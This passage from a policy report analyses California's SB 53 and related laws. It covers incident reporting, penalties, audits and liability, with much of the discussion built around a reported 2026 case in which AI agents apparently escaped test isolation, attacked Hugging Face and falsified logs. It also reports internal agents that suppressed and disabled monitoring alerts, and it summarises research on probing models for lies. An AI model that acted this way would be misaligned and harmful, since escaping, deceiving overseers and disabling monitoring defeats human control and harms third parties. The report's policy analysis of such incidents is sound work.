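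| The model did so to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents escaped isolation, and false logs make monitoring less reliable | The false entries may have had another purpose |
| The deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | OpenAI was testing hacking ability, not whether its models would deceive the company | The deception took place during a test in which OpenAI had asked the models to defeat security measures |
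| The behaviour demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | The models attacked a real company without human direction | OpenAI had reduced its safeguards, and the act gives no baseline for measuring an increase |

The exception for evaluations has caused the most confusion. It applies only to tests that the developer designed to bring out "this behavior," which in the act means a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. If a model lied to its overseers during a test of its knowledge of biology, the exception would not cover the lie.

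OpenAI's test is a closer case, because hacking consists largely of getting around security controls. The company could argue that by asking its models to hack, it was eliciting the general behaviour that the exception describes. But it had asked them to attack the test's targets, not its own monitoring, so the exception probably doesn't cover the faked logs unless the test's design documents show otherwise.

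Press accounts overstated the exception for evaluations. The act has no general exclusion for safety evaluations, but KQED reported that it "expressly excludes" the kind OpenAI was running. Pho goes further and describes all reportable incidents as happening outside an evaluation. But the loss-of-control category has no exception for evaluations, so a developer would have to report a model that killed someone during a test.

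Other summaries leave out deception. Davis Wright Tremaine lists only the three categories that require harm. The background paper for the August hearing says the duty covers incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, although the privacy committee's analysis of the bill had listed all four categories a year earlier. A legislator who relied on the background paper would have concluded that SB 53 did not apply to an attack that injured nobody.

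The state's best argument concerns the last element, the increase in catastrophic risk. Lindsay told the hearing that the conditions behind the attack were not representative of how OpenAI normally deploys its models. If the behaviour depended on those conditions, it may be weak evidence about the chance of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. But OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot". According to the Los Angeles Times, it said that without proper safeguards, highly capable agents could now "work around technical controls" and take dangerous actions that no human had directed. A regulator could reasonably treat that as an admission that the danger was greater than people had thought.

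On the public evidence, the deception category might well have applied, but nobody can be sure without knowing why the agents falsified their logs. If it did, the 15-day reporting period would have ended on about 5 August, counting from OpenAI's announcement, though it could have ended sooner if OpenAI had discovered the deception earlier. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports an allegation that the company ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes. The act doesn't say whether the period starts when staff notice an event or when they recognise it as reportable.

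A later discovery may fit the category better. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI would have a harder time invoking the exception for evaluations, because the agents were in internal use. The state would still have to show deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk. Reports to OES are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent one.

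### The state's answer and its critics

Snow told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, and that the state knew of it and the similar incidents only because the companies had disclosed them voluntarily. An OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a good reason to exclude an ordinary hack of an AI company's servers, but a less persuasive one for excluding an attack carried out by the company's own model.

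Neither statement explains why the deception category did not apply. Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Snow whether the portal had received any reports. He did not give a number, but said that OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI had not met the threshold. She then summarized the requirements as a computing threshold, a spending threshold, and injury or death to 50 people or a billion dollars in damage. That list is wrong in several ways, since the act has no spending threshold and one injury can be enough, but Snow did not correct it. Neither of them mentioned deception in that exchange.

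OES's view is not a formal ruling, and the Attorney General, who enforces the act, could disagree, though his November lawsuit over the attack was brought under other laws. For now, developers have reason to think the state interprets the duty narrowly. Snow said OES had since briefed developers on their reporting obligations and was writing procedures for handling serious reports.

Bauer-Kahan said SB 53 left "gaping holes" in the state's ability to learn about very serious cyberattacks that cause less than $1 billion in damage. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. She expected the companies' voluntary accounts to be more useful to the state than anything it would receive under the law.

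Her last point is probably true of this incident, because OpenAI published far more than a "short and plain statement". But a company that discloses voluntarily decides what to leave out. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that it was still unclear what OpenAI had known and when, and that the independent report hardly discussed the company's organisational failures. A report under SB 53 would have established at least a date and a formal description, which the Attorney General could later have compared with other evidence. It would not have answered most of Calvin's questions, because the act doesn't require a developer to explain the causes of an incident or list earlier warnings.

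### Actual harm or near misses

The underlying disagreement is about when a reporting duty should begin. A rule that requires reports only after actual harm produces a few serious reports, which a small office can investigate properly. A rule that also covers near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, gives earlier warning, but it creates more work for companies and produces many reports that turn out to be unimportant.

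For the most part, SB 53 requires incident reports only after harm has occurred, which fits poorly with the act's purpose. In the opening findings, the legislature says that incident reports should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". An emerging risk is, almost by definition, one that hasn't yet hurt many people. If the state hears about escaped models only after one injures someone, it loses the chance to learn from earlier escapes.

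Some evidence from 2026 suggests that the number of near-miss reports would be manageable. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems. A rule limited to unauthorised access to outside systems would have required three reports from that search. A rule covering every loss of control during testing would have required more than 80 from OpenAI, if the complaint is accurate. As International Business Times UK points out, those were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and many may have been trivial. OES could handle either number from one company, but a vaguer rule covering any unexpected behaviour might require thousands.

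Anthropic's search also shows how one report can lead to another, since the company searched because of OpenAI's public disclosure. A confidential report to OES would not have prompted the search unless OES had passed on a warning, which is one reason to combine confidential reports with quick alerts to other developers.

Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of unsafe aviation events, including those that caused no damage, from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others. It removes identifying details and shares the lessons with the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. NASA is a good recipient partly because it does not regulate the people who report.

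SB 53 offers developers confidentiality but no protection from penalties. A developer that reports a model's escape may be giving the state evidence that it broke its own framework, so it has a reason to interpret the definition of a reportable incident narrowly. California could protect prompt and honest reports of near misses, but full immunity would be risky in an industry with so few companies, because one developer could use it to avoid the consequences of repeated carelessness. Anonymity would also work less well for AI developers than it does for pilots, because a handful of companies are easier to identify than thousands of pilots.

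Data-breach laws use a simpler trigger. California requires a business to notify people when an unauthorised person acquires certain personal information about them, even if no one has misused it. But that duty falls on the business that held the data. After the July attack, any such notice would have had to come from Hugging Face, the victim, not OpenAI. An equivalent rule for AI would have to place the duty on the developer whose model broke in.

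The state could use both thresholds, with a different reporting channel for each. A developer might have to report any unauthorised entry into an outsider's systems within days, but list escapes contained inside its own network in the quarterly summaries it already sends to OES. The state would get prompt notice of events that affect other people and could still watch for patterns in the smaller ones.

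### Proposals to change the duty

OpenAI proposed two changes to SB 53 on 21 August 2026, in a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The first would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The second would require developers to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models cannot get around the developer's internal controls.

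Press accounts exaggerated somewhat in treating this as a reversal. Engadget says OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024, but Wiener had not yet introduced the bill. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) notes that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom did not name the bill, and describes the new position as a change of emphasis.

The proposed duty to monitor would be an important addition to SB 53, because each developer now decides how closely to watch its models. The duty would set a minimum for every covered company, and it would also cover the stage of development at which the July attack began.

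The proposal is weak as a change to incident reporting, though. The quoted passages cover monitoring but not reports to the state, so a developer could detect an attack, tell nobody and still comply. The definition also requires a threat to confidential information, so it might not cover a model that deleted a hospital's files, or one that took over another company's computers without reading anything confidential. Legislators could fix both problems by requiring a report whenever monitoring detects unauthorised access to, or interference with, a third party's systems.

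The proposal does not appear to have become law. OpenAI published it ten days before the legislature's two-year session ended on 31 August, which left almost no time to pass an amendment. Snow had told the August hearing that OES was still evaluating the act's thresholds and would work with legislators on any changes needed. In November, Ziosi and her co-authors at Carnegie wrote that California still had work to do, including making sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

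Legislators were considering another AI safety bill that summer, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813. It would create a state commission on AI safety standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The committee's analysis is dated 1 July, before the Hugging Face attack, so the bill did not begin as a response to the attack.

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It doesn't require the department to review the definition of "critical safety incident", so any change to the four categories of incident will have to start with the legislature.

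## Penalties, enforcement and outside checks

If a large frontier developer breaks SB 53, only California's Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, not a district attorney, customer or rival developer. The act gives neither him nor OES the power to impose a fine, so he has to sue for the penalty. Cities and counties can't add their own penalties, because the act overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

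Victims cannot sue under SB 53, as the National Law Review notes, even if a developer skipped a promised test and its model then wrecked their computers. If the developer punished an employee for reporting the skipped test, the employee could sue under the act, but only over the punishment.

Under the act's text in AGORA, the penalty depends on "the severity of the violation" and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, a tenth of the maximum in an earlier version of the bill. The act sets no minimum and doesn't explain how to judge severity. A court would probably consider how dangerous the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the developer knew about it. It is less clear that a judge could impose a larger penalty just because the developer is rich, since wealth does not make a violation more severe.

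SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a violation, but SB 53 has no equivalent for breaches of a framework. A developer that paid a penalty for skipping a test would not have to run it, though it would risk another penalty if it skipped the next one. To get a court order changing a developer's conduct, the state has to rely on other laws, as it did in its November suit against OpenAI.

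### What counts as one violation

SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation, and the size of a penalty could depend more on how violations are counted than on the cap of $1 million for each. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have outside testing done before every release, then releases four models without it. The state could count four violations and seek up to $4 million. The developer could argue that it made one decision, to stop using outside testers, and owes at most $1 million.

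Long breaches raise a similar problem. If a developer turns off promised monitoring for 100 days, the state might want to count each day as a separate violation and seek $100 million. That claim would probably fail, because legislators who want daily penalties usually provide for them expressly, and SB 53 has no such provision.

A developer can also breach several duties in one episode. It might skip a promised test and then state in its transparency report that it ran the test. The state could seek one penalty for departing from the framework, a second for the false statement and a third for publishing a report that does not meet the act's requirements. The developer would object that the second and third penalties punish the same wrong. The act lists the two violations separately and requires courts to interpret it liberally, which helps the state, but judges are often reluctant to multiply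 penalties when a statute is unclear.

The maximum penalty could depend heavily on how violations are counted. The complaint against OpenAI alleges more than 80 losses of control. If each was a separate violation of OpenAI's framework, the maximum would exceed $80 million. If they all came from one badly designed test environment, OpenAI could argue for a maximum of $1 million. Both figures are only illustrations, because nobody has shown that each event violated the framework.

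### How much a million dollars matters

The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the heavier duties. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005%. European fines, by contrast, can rise with a company's turnover.

The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. That half, about $183 billion, is 183,000 times the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation. Venture capital is not revenue, but a company that can raise this much is unlikely to change its plans to avoid a $1 million penalty.

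A developer that cared only about the penalty would compare its gain from a breach with the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a promised outside test costs $500,000 and the state catches one skipped test in ten. With the penalty capped at $1 million, the expected penalty for skipping the test is at most $100,000, so skipping saves money. The chance of paying would have to rise to 50% before the expected penalty could match the cost of the test. Better detection could therefore make the existing cap an adequate deterrent for cheap safeguards. But if following the framework meant delaying a product worth hundreds of millions of dollars, even certain detection would not be enough.

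Real companies also care about consequences other than the capped penalty. A judgment that a developer broke its own safety rules could embarrass it and make recruiting harder. Investors might demand better terms or delay a share sale until they knew how large the problem was. Government agencies and other cautious customers might choose a different supplier. The Attorney General could also obtain internal documents during the case that might support larger claims under other laws.

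It is hard to say how large these effects are. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced stronger controls on its agents and more isolated test environments. It did so before the state sued and without any SB 53 penalty. Bad publicity may have been one reason, but the company may also have been worried about lawsuits or about the attack itself. Concern for reputation also does little to deter breaches that outsiders never hear about, including many that happen before a model's release.

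SB 53 does little to strengthen the pressure government buyers can put on developers. It does not bar developers that violate it from state contracts. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so a federal customer could in principle release a developer from some of its duties under the act.

### Comparing documents with conduct

The easiest way to find a breach is to check each promise in a developer's framework against the developer's own account in its transparency report, much as the Midas Project did in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

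This method works best when a developer is candid. OpenAI's admission about the limits of its monitoring helped the Midas Project's case, and a developer that omitted such an admission would be harder to catch. For models used only inside a company, outsiders have no transparency report to compare.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can see what the published documents leave out. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting certain information, or from using a contract or company policy to prevent the report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. The protection also covers dangers from models below the 10^26 threshold, as long as the employer is a frontier developer.

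If the developer retaliates, the employee can sue. The employee first has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons even without the report. This rule favours employees, because an employer can usually find some complaint about a person's work.

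A court can order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and the developer cannot suspend the order by appealing. When deciding whether to grant a temporary order, the court must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from speaking up. An employee who wins can recover reasonable legal fees.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director whom the report accuses.

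*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The definition of a covered employee supports the complaint about eligibility, because it includes only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A member of a safety team would qualify, but an engineer who worked on making models faster and noticed one hiding its actions probably would not. The September 2025 amendments removed protection for contractors, including outside testers.

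The engineer would still have some protection. SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, and expressly recognises that employees outside the narrow definition may use it to report violations of the act. These employees therefore lack protection when they report dangers that break no law. That gap could be large, because the act lets developers write most of their own rules. If a developer did not promise in its framework to isolate models during testing, poor isolation might be very dangerous without being a violation.

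The new protection also depends on who receives the report. It covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, or a covered colleague with authority to deal with the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists, legislators, or OES, even though developers send their own incident reports to OES.

The new section lists only injunctions and legal fees as remedies for whistleblowers, but these are in addition to the remedies under all other state laws. An employee may therefore also be able to claim lost pay under the general whistleblower law. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) describes relief as limited to injunctions and legal fees, which may understate the remedies available. The $1 million civil penalty does not apply to retaliation, because the whistleblower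 rules are in a different code from the duties that the penalty enforces.

### Subpoenas

If the Attorney General suspects a breach, he can demand documents and answers, but only under other laws, because SB 53 gives him no new investigative powers. At the end of September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena that covered more than the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company. The department also said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more generally.

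OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In November, Bonta's office said OpenAI had still not answered its detailed questions and that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". OpenAI may dispute that account, but the subpoena came more than two months after OpenAI publicly acknowledged its models' role in the attack. Once an incident is known, subpoenas can establish what happened, but they are a slow way to discover incidents in the first place.

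### The two audit laws of September 2026

Regular audits would not depend on a leak or an incident. Senator Wiener predicted in February 2026 that the audit provisions missing from SB 53 might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, but neither requires any developer to undergo an audit.

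Senator McNerney's SB 813, as enacted (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to set up a process for designating "independent verification organizations". These are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods to measure them. An earlier version would have created a new state commission for the task. The agency must publish the application requirements, the criteria for choosing organisations and the procedures for suspending them by 1 January 2028. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

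A designated organisation may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The organisation must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, funding and governance. The first report is due no sooner than twelve months after designation, so legislators may not see one before 2029.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates a wider group of auditors. The final text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) applies to anyone who audits the internal controls or processes an AI system needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would be covered. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out such an audit without registering with the state.

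| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What it sets up | State designation of auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk | A public register of auditors who check compliance with state law |
| When it starts | The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the rules | The register must exist by 1 January 2029, when registration becomes compulsory for auditors |
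| What auditors must do | Designated organisations report yearly on their methods and independence | Register, stay independent, give the client a detailed report and keep records for ten years |
| What developers must do | Nothing | Nothing, unless another law requires an audit |
| Effect on liability for harm | An audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it | No rule on developers' liability |

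To keep auditors independent, AB 1405 bars them from evaluating their own work and from assigning anyone who held a relevant job at the client within the past twelve months. It also bars anyone from negotiating for a job with a client while auditing it. Licensed accountants can satisfy these rules by following their own profession's standards. An auditor that breaks the law can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the Attorney General.

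The auditor must report whether the client has "implemented and adhered to internal safety standards and protocols" within the scope of the audit, which is almost exactly the question of whether a developer has followed its framework under SB 53. The report must also describe any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. But the auditor gives the report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state, so a developer could learn from an audit that it had broken its framework and keep the result private.

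AB 1405 protects an auditing firm's staff if they report that the firm is breaking the law's rules, but not if they warn the state that the firm's client is endangering the public. SB 53 would not normally protect them either, because they do not work for the developer.

The title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading, since neither of the two laws requires developers to use an auditor. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* more accurately calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework". Bauer-Kahan told CBS News that California could not expect industry to "grade its own homework", but a developer can still assess itself unless another law, such as Illinois's, requires audits.

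The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by a model that a private body had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). This would have strongly encouraged developers to seek certification, but an injured person could have lost a claim because a certifier had made a mistake. The enacted law does not grant this immunity. A developer can use an audit as evidence that it took care, but the injured person can still win. Failing to meet one of the law's standards does not by itself make a developer liable.

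### What an auditor needs to see

An audit is limited by the auditor's access, as in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked through seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not run the main model involved in the attack, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

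Goyal and colleagues tested how far an auditor can compensate for limited access with more data or more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They then varied how much of the audited model's internal activity each probe could see, how many queries it could use and how large it was. Each probe had one of three jobs:

- estimating whether a model treated two groups of people differently;
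- detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different question;
- detecting lies told by a language model.

For the fairness task, extra data and computing power helped more than extra access, because an auditor who can ask enough questions can measure unequal treatment from the answers alone. For detecting swapped answers, access was decisive. Access to the model's early layers helped most, which makes sense because those layers still carry a clear trace of the question the model actually received. For detecting lies, access to a single internal layer mattered most, while more data and computing power helped modestly. More access did not always improve the results when the probes were tested on kinds of lies they had not been trained on.

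These findings suggest that California should not set one level of access for every audit. For some tasks, a developer worried about trade secrets might reasonably offer an auditor more queries instead of internal access, but not when the auditor needs to know whether the developer is manipulating the evidence. However, the first two tasks used small classifiers built for the study, and the third used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A much more capable model might lie in ways these probes would miss.

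The study also leaves out much of what an SB 53 audit would require. To check whether a developer followed its framework, an auditor would need to know who approved a release, what the test results were at the time and whether the promised monitoring was switched on. Those facts are in emails, meeting records and activity logs, not in the model. Goyal and colleagues note that researchers could extend their method to documents and logs, but they did not test either. For this kind of audit, a right to inspect company records may be more useful than access to a model's internal layers.

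### Enforcement so far

By late November 2026, no action seeking a penalty under SB 53 had become public. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a state suit against OpenAI, but that suit relies on other laws. The Attorney General may have closed other inquiries privately or still be pursuing them.

The lack of penalties is poor evidence that developers are complying. At the August 2026 hearing on the Hugging Face attack, Bauer-Kahan said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. She was describing what the state doesn't know, not accusing every developer of breaking the law. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework, but not whether it has followed the parts on internal testing, security and staff decisions.

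From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the whistleblower reports his office has reviewed, in addition to the OES summary of incidents. Neither summary has to state whether any developer followed its framework.

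## Liability for harm under general law

SB 53 adds no new liability for harm, but developers remain liable under general law. A person injured in California by a frontier model can sue its developer under the rules that apply to any other business.

Section 5(c) of SB 53, in AGORA's copy of the act, makes the new duties "cumulative" with duties under other law. Complying with SB 53 does not relieve a developer of any other duty, and the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Suppose a developer publishes a framework, follows it exactly and files every report on time, but its model then shuts down a hospital's computers. The developer owes no penalty under SB 53, but the hospital can still sue, and the developer's compliance with the act does not defeat the claim.

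Attorney General Rob Bonta took a similar view of AI companies shortly before legislators passed the act. "All antitrust laws apply, all consumer protection laws apply, all criminal laws apply," he said in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). In a later statement on the OpenAI subpoena, he added that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure their models do not carry out cyberattacks, including during testing. Courts have yet to decide how far this prosecutor's view holds for a model that attacks outsiders on its own.

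### The claims an injured person could bring

Negligence is the default claim. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes people and companies responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care, and it applies without a special statute on AI. The injured person usually has the most difficulty identifying a precaution the developer should have taken and showing that it would have prevented the harm, and most of the evidence is inside the company.

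Since 1963 California courts have held manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products, even if the manufacturer was careful, and since 1969 they have allowed bystanders to sue as well as buyers. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead where it concerned the app's design, but this was an early ruling by one trial court. Strict liability covers products that a company puts on the market. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased research system, so a product claim would be hard to apply to that attack.

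Courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. A claimant could argue that training or testing a powerful hacking model is abnormally dangerous because ordinary care cannot make it safe. No appellate court appears to have accepted that argument for AI.

Negligence law may also prevent businesses from recovering purely financial losses after a large cyberattack. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court ruled against businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak emptied the surrounding neighbourhood. It held that they could not recover in negligence because they had suffered no injury or property damage. If an AI model stopped a payment network for a week, thousands of shops might be in the same position. SB 53 counts damage to intangible property towards its $1 billion threshold for catastrophic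 risk, but that definition does not control a negligence claim.

Plaintiffs are already suing AI developers under general law. In San Francisco's Superior Court, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines strict product liability and negligence with claims under the UCL, California's law on unfair business practices. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds a claim for wrongful death. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general sued both in June 2026 on grounds including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The Associated Press reports that by November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages violence.

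The eight states' suits concern what a chatbot told its users, so most of their subject matter falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. They will still help settle questions that would arise after a catastrophe, such as whether a model is a product and how much care a developer owes.

### How the prospect of paying changes behaviour

Economists value liability mainly for its effect before an accident. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the standard account in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will take a precaution if it costs less than the damages the company expects to avoid. The government only has to make the company pay when harm occurs, and does not need to know which precautions work.

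Shavell identified two conditions in which liability fails to deter harm. The harm may exceed what the company can pay, so the company has no financial reason to care about the excess. Or the company may expect to escape a suit because each victim lost too little to hire a lawyer, the harm appears years later, or nobody can prove who caused it. Safety regulation works better in these cases, since a regulator can act before any harm occurs and does not depend on victims to sue.

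Liability also works better than regulation when companies know more about their risks than the government does, as frontier AI companies plainly do. It costs less to run when accidents are rare, because courts act only after an accident, while regulators have to supervise every company. Shavell concluded that the two work best together when neither is adequate alone.

An invented example shows how large the gaps can be. A developer can buy a $20 million safeguard that lowers its model's chance of causing $1.2 billion in harm from 3% to 1%. The safeguard prevents $24 million in expected harm (2% of $1.2 billion), so society gains a net $4 million if the developer buys it.

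| What the developer faces | What it saves by buying the safeguard | Does it buy at $20 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for the full $1.2 billion | $24 million | Yes |
| A $1 million penalty with a 50% chance of being imposed | $0.5 million | No |
| Liability, but only $600 million with which to pay | $12 million | No |
| The same limited liability plus the penalty | About $12.5 million | No |

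The penalty would have to be $40 million to justify buying the safeguard by itself, or $16 million to make up the shortfall when the developer can pay only $600 million. The second row also favours SB 53, because the act penalises a developer for skipping this safeguard only if its framework promised it. A developer that never made that promise avoids no penalty by buying the safeguard.

Even a developer that could pay damages in full might not buy the safety measure. If victims have only an 80% chance of winning, the expected saving falls from $24 million to $19.2 million, just below the cost. The break-even chance is about 83%, and few lawyers would promise a client those odds in a case about a new technology.

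The table assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays for any harm that occurs. Under negligence, it pays only if it was careless. American judges sometimes test for carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, as Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. By that test, a developer is careless if it declines to spend $20 million to prevent $24 million in expected harm. If it buys the safeguard, it owes nothing even if the accident still happens, so it saves the full $36 million it would otherwise expect to pay in damages. With only $600 million at stake, however, the saving is $18 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer still does not buy it.

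The need to prove causation can also distort the result. Courts normally ask whether carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. In the example, the safeguard would have prevented two out of three accidents, so victims could meet that test in every case. If it had reduced the risk only from 3% to 2%, it would have prevented one accident in three, and victims with no other evidence of causation would lose every case. A careless developer would then owe nothing and have no legal reason to buy even a $5 million safeguard that prevented $12 million in expected harm.

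The model leaves out a lot. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to tell 3% from 1%. The safeguard might delay a release, and the lost sales could far exceed its price. Other omitted factors favor the safeguard. After a disaster, executives could lose their jobs and the company could lose customers, and it would also have to pay legal fees and insurance premiums. Managers may also care about not hurting people. The figures help show where each incentive weakens, but they do not predict what any real developer would do.

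The $600 million limit is realistic for a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold. The largest developers could probably pay $1.2 billion, so for them the limit matters only in much bigger disasters, which are the kind SB 53 is meant to address.

### The case for stricter liability

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, could do much more about these disasters. He starts from the point that AI developers keep most of the profit from a risky model while strangers bear much of the risk. Negligence law corrects this only partly. Because nobody yet knows how to make such models reliably safe, a developer might take every precaution that a court would recognise as reasonable and still release a dangerous model, leaving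 victims unable to show that the developer was careless.

He therefore wants courts or legislators to treat training and deploying advanced models as an abnormally dangerous activity. In the example above, a developer that had bought the safeguard would still impose $12 million in expected harm on other people. The developer could ignore that harm under negligence, but strict liability would make it take the harm into account when deciding whether to build the model, or how many more to build.

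Weil's more unusual proposal concerns harms too large for any developer or insurer to pay for, including human extinction, after which no lawsuit would be possible. Courts would address these harms through cases in which a smaller accident could easily have been much worse. The developer would pay for the actual harm plus punitive damages reflecting the catastrophe it had risked. Weil would allow punitive damages even if no human had acted maliciously, and would require developers to carry liability insurance so that they could pay.

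Suppose a project has a 1% chance of an ordinary accident and a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million. To make the developer bear that cost through ordinary accidents alone, a court would have to add $10 billion to the damages each time one happened. The jury would have to estimate the one in 10,000 chance, and any error would change the added damages proportionally.

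Current law would not allow such an award. California permits punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. In 2003 the United States Supreme Court held that few awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. Legislators could change California's rule but not the constitutional limit.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, would instead limit developers' liability. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that private bodies overseen by the government certify developers that choose to take part. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort liability for what customers do with their models. He worries that judges and juries would otherwise make AI policy slowly and unpredictably, one lawsuit at a time, and that a vague standard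 of care gives developers little idea in advance of what to do.

Ball is right that legal uncertainty has drawbacks. A developer that cannot tell what a court will demand may spend money on legal defence that it could have spent on safety, or withhold a useful model. His argument is strongest for misuse, because the maker of a general-purpose tool has limited control over its customers. It is much weaker for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where no customer was involved and the developer controlled the model, the test and the network.

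Weil's strict liability also seems easiest to defend in that situation, because a developer testing an unreleased model with reduced safeguards has the best information about the danger and the most power to limit it. His punitive damages are harder to defend, since they would have the largest effect where the evidence is thinnest. Mandatory insurance is a more modest way to deal with developers' limited assets. If an insurer covered the full $1.2 billion and set its premium by the developer's precautions, buying the safeguard would cut the premium by about $24 million. That depends on insurers being able to tell a good safeguard from a bad one, and the tests for doing so are immature.

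### How published promises become evidence

SB 53 may help injured people even though it gives them no claim, because it makes developers write down what they know. In a negligence case, a claimant can use a developer's framework to show that the developer foresaw a danger and that a precaution was practical, since the developer proposed to use it. For example, a claimant would have strong initial evidence if the developer promised to monitor every agent and a log showed that nobody did.

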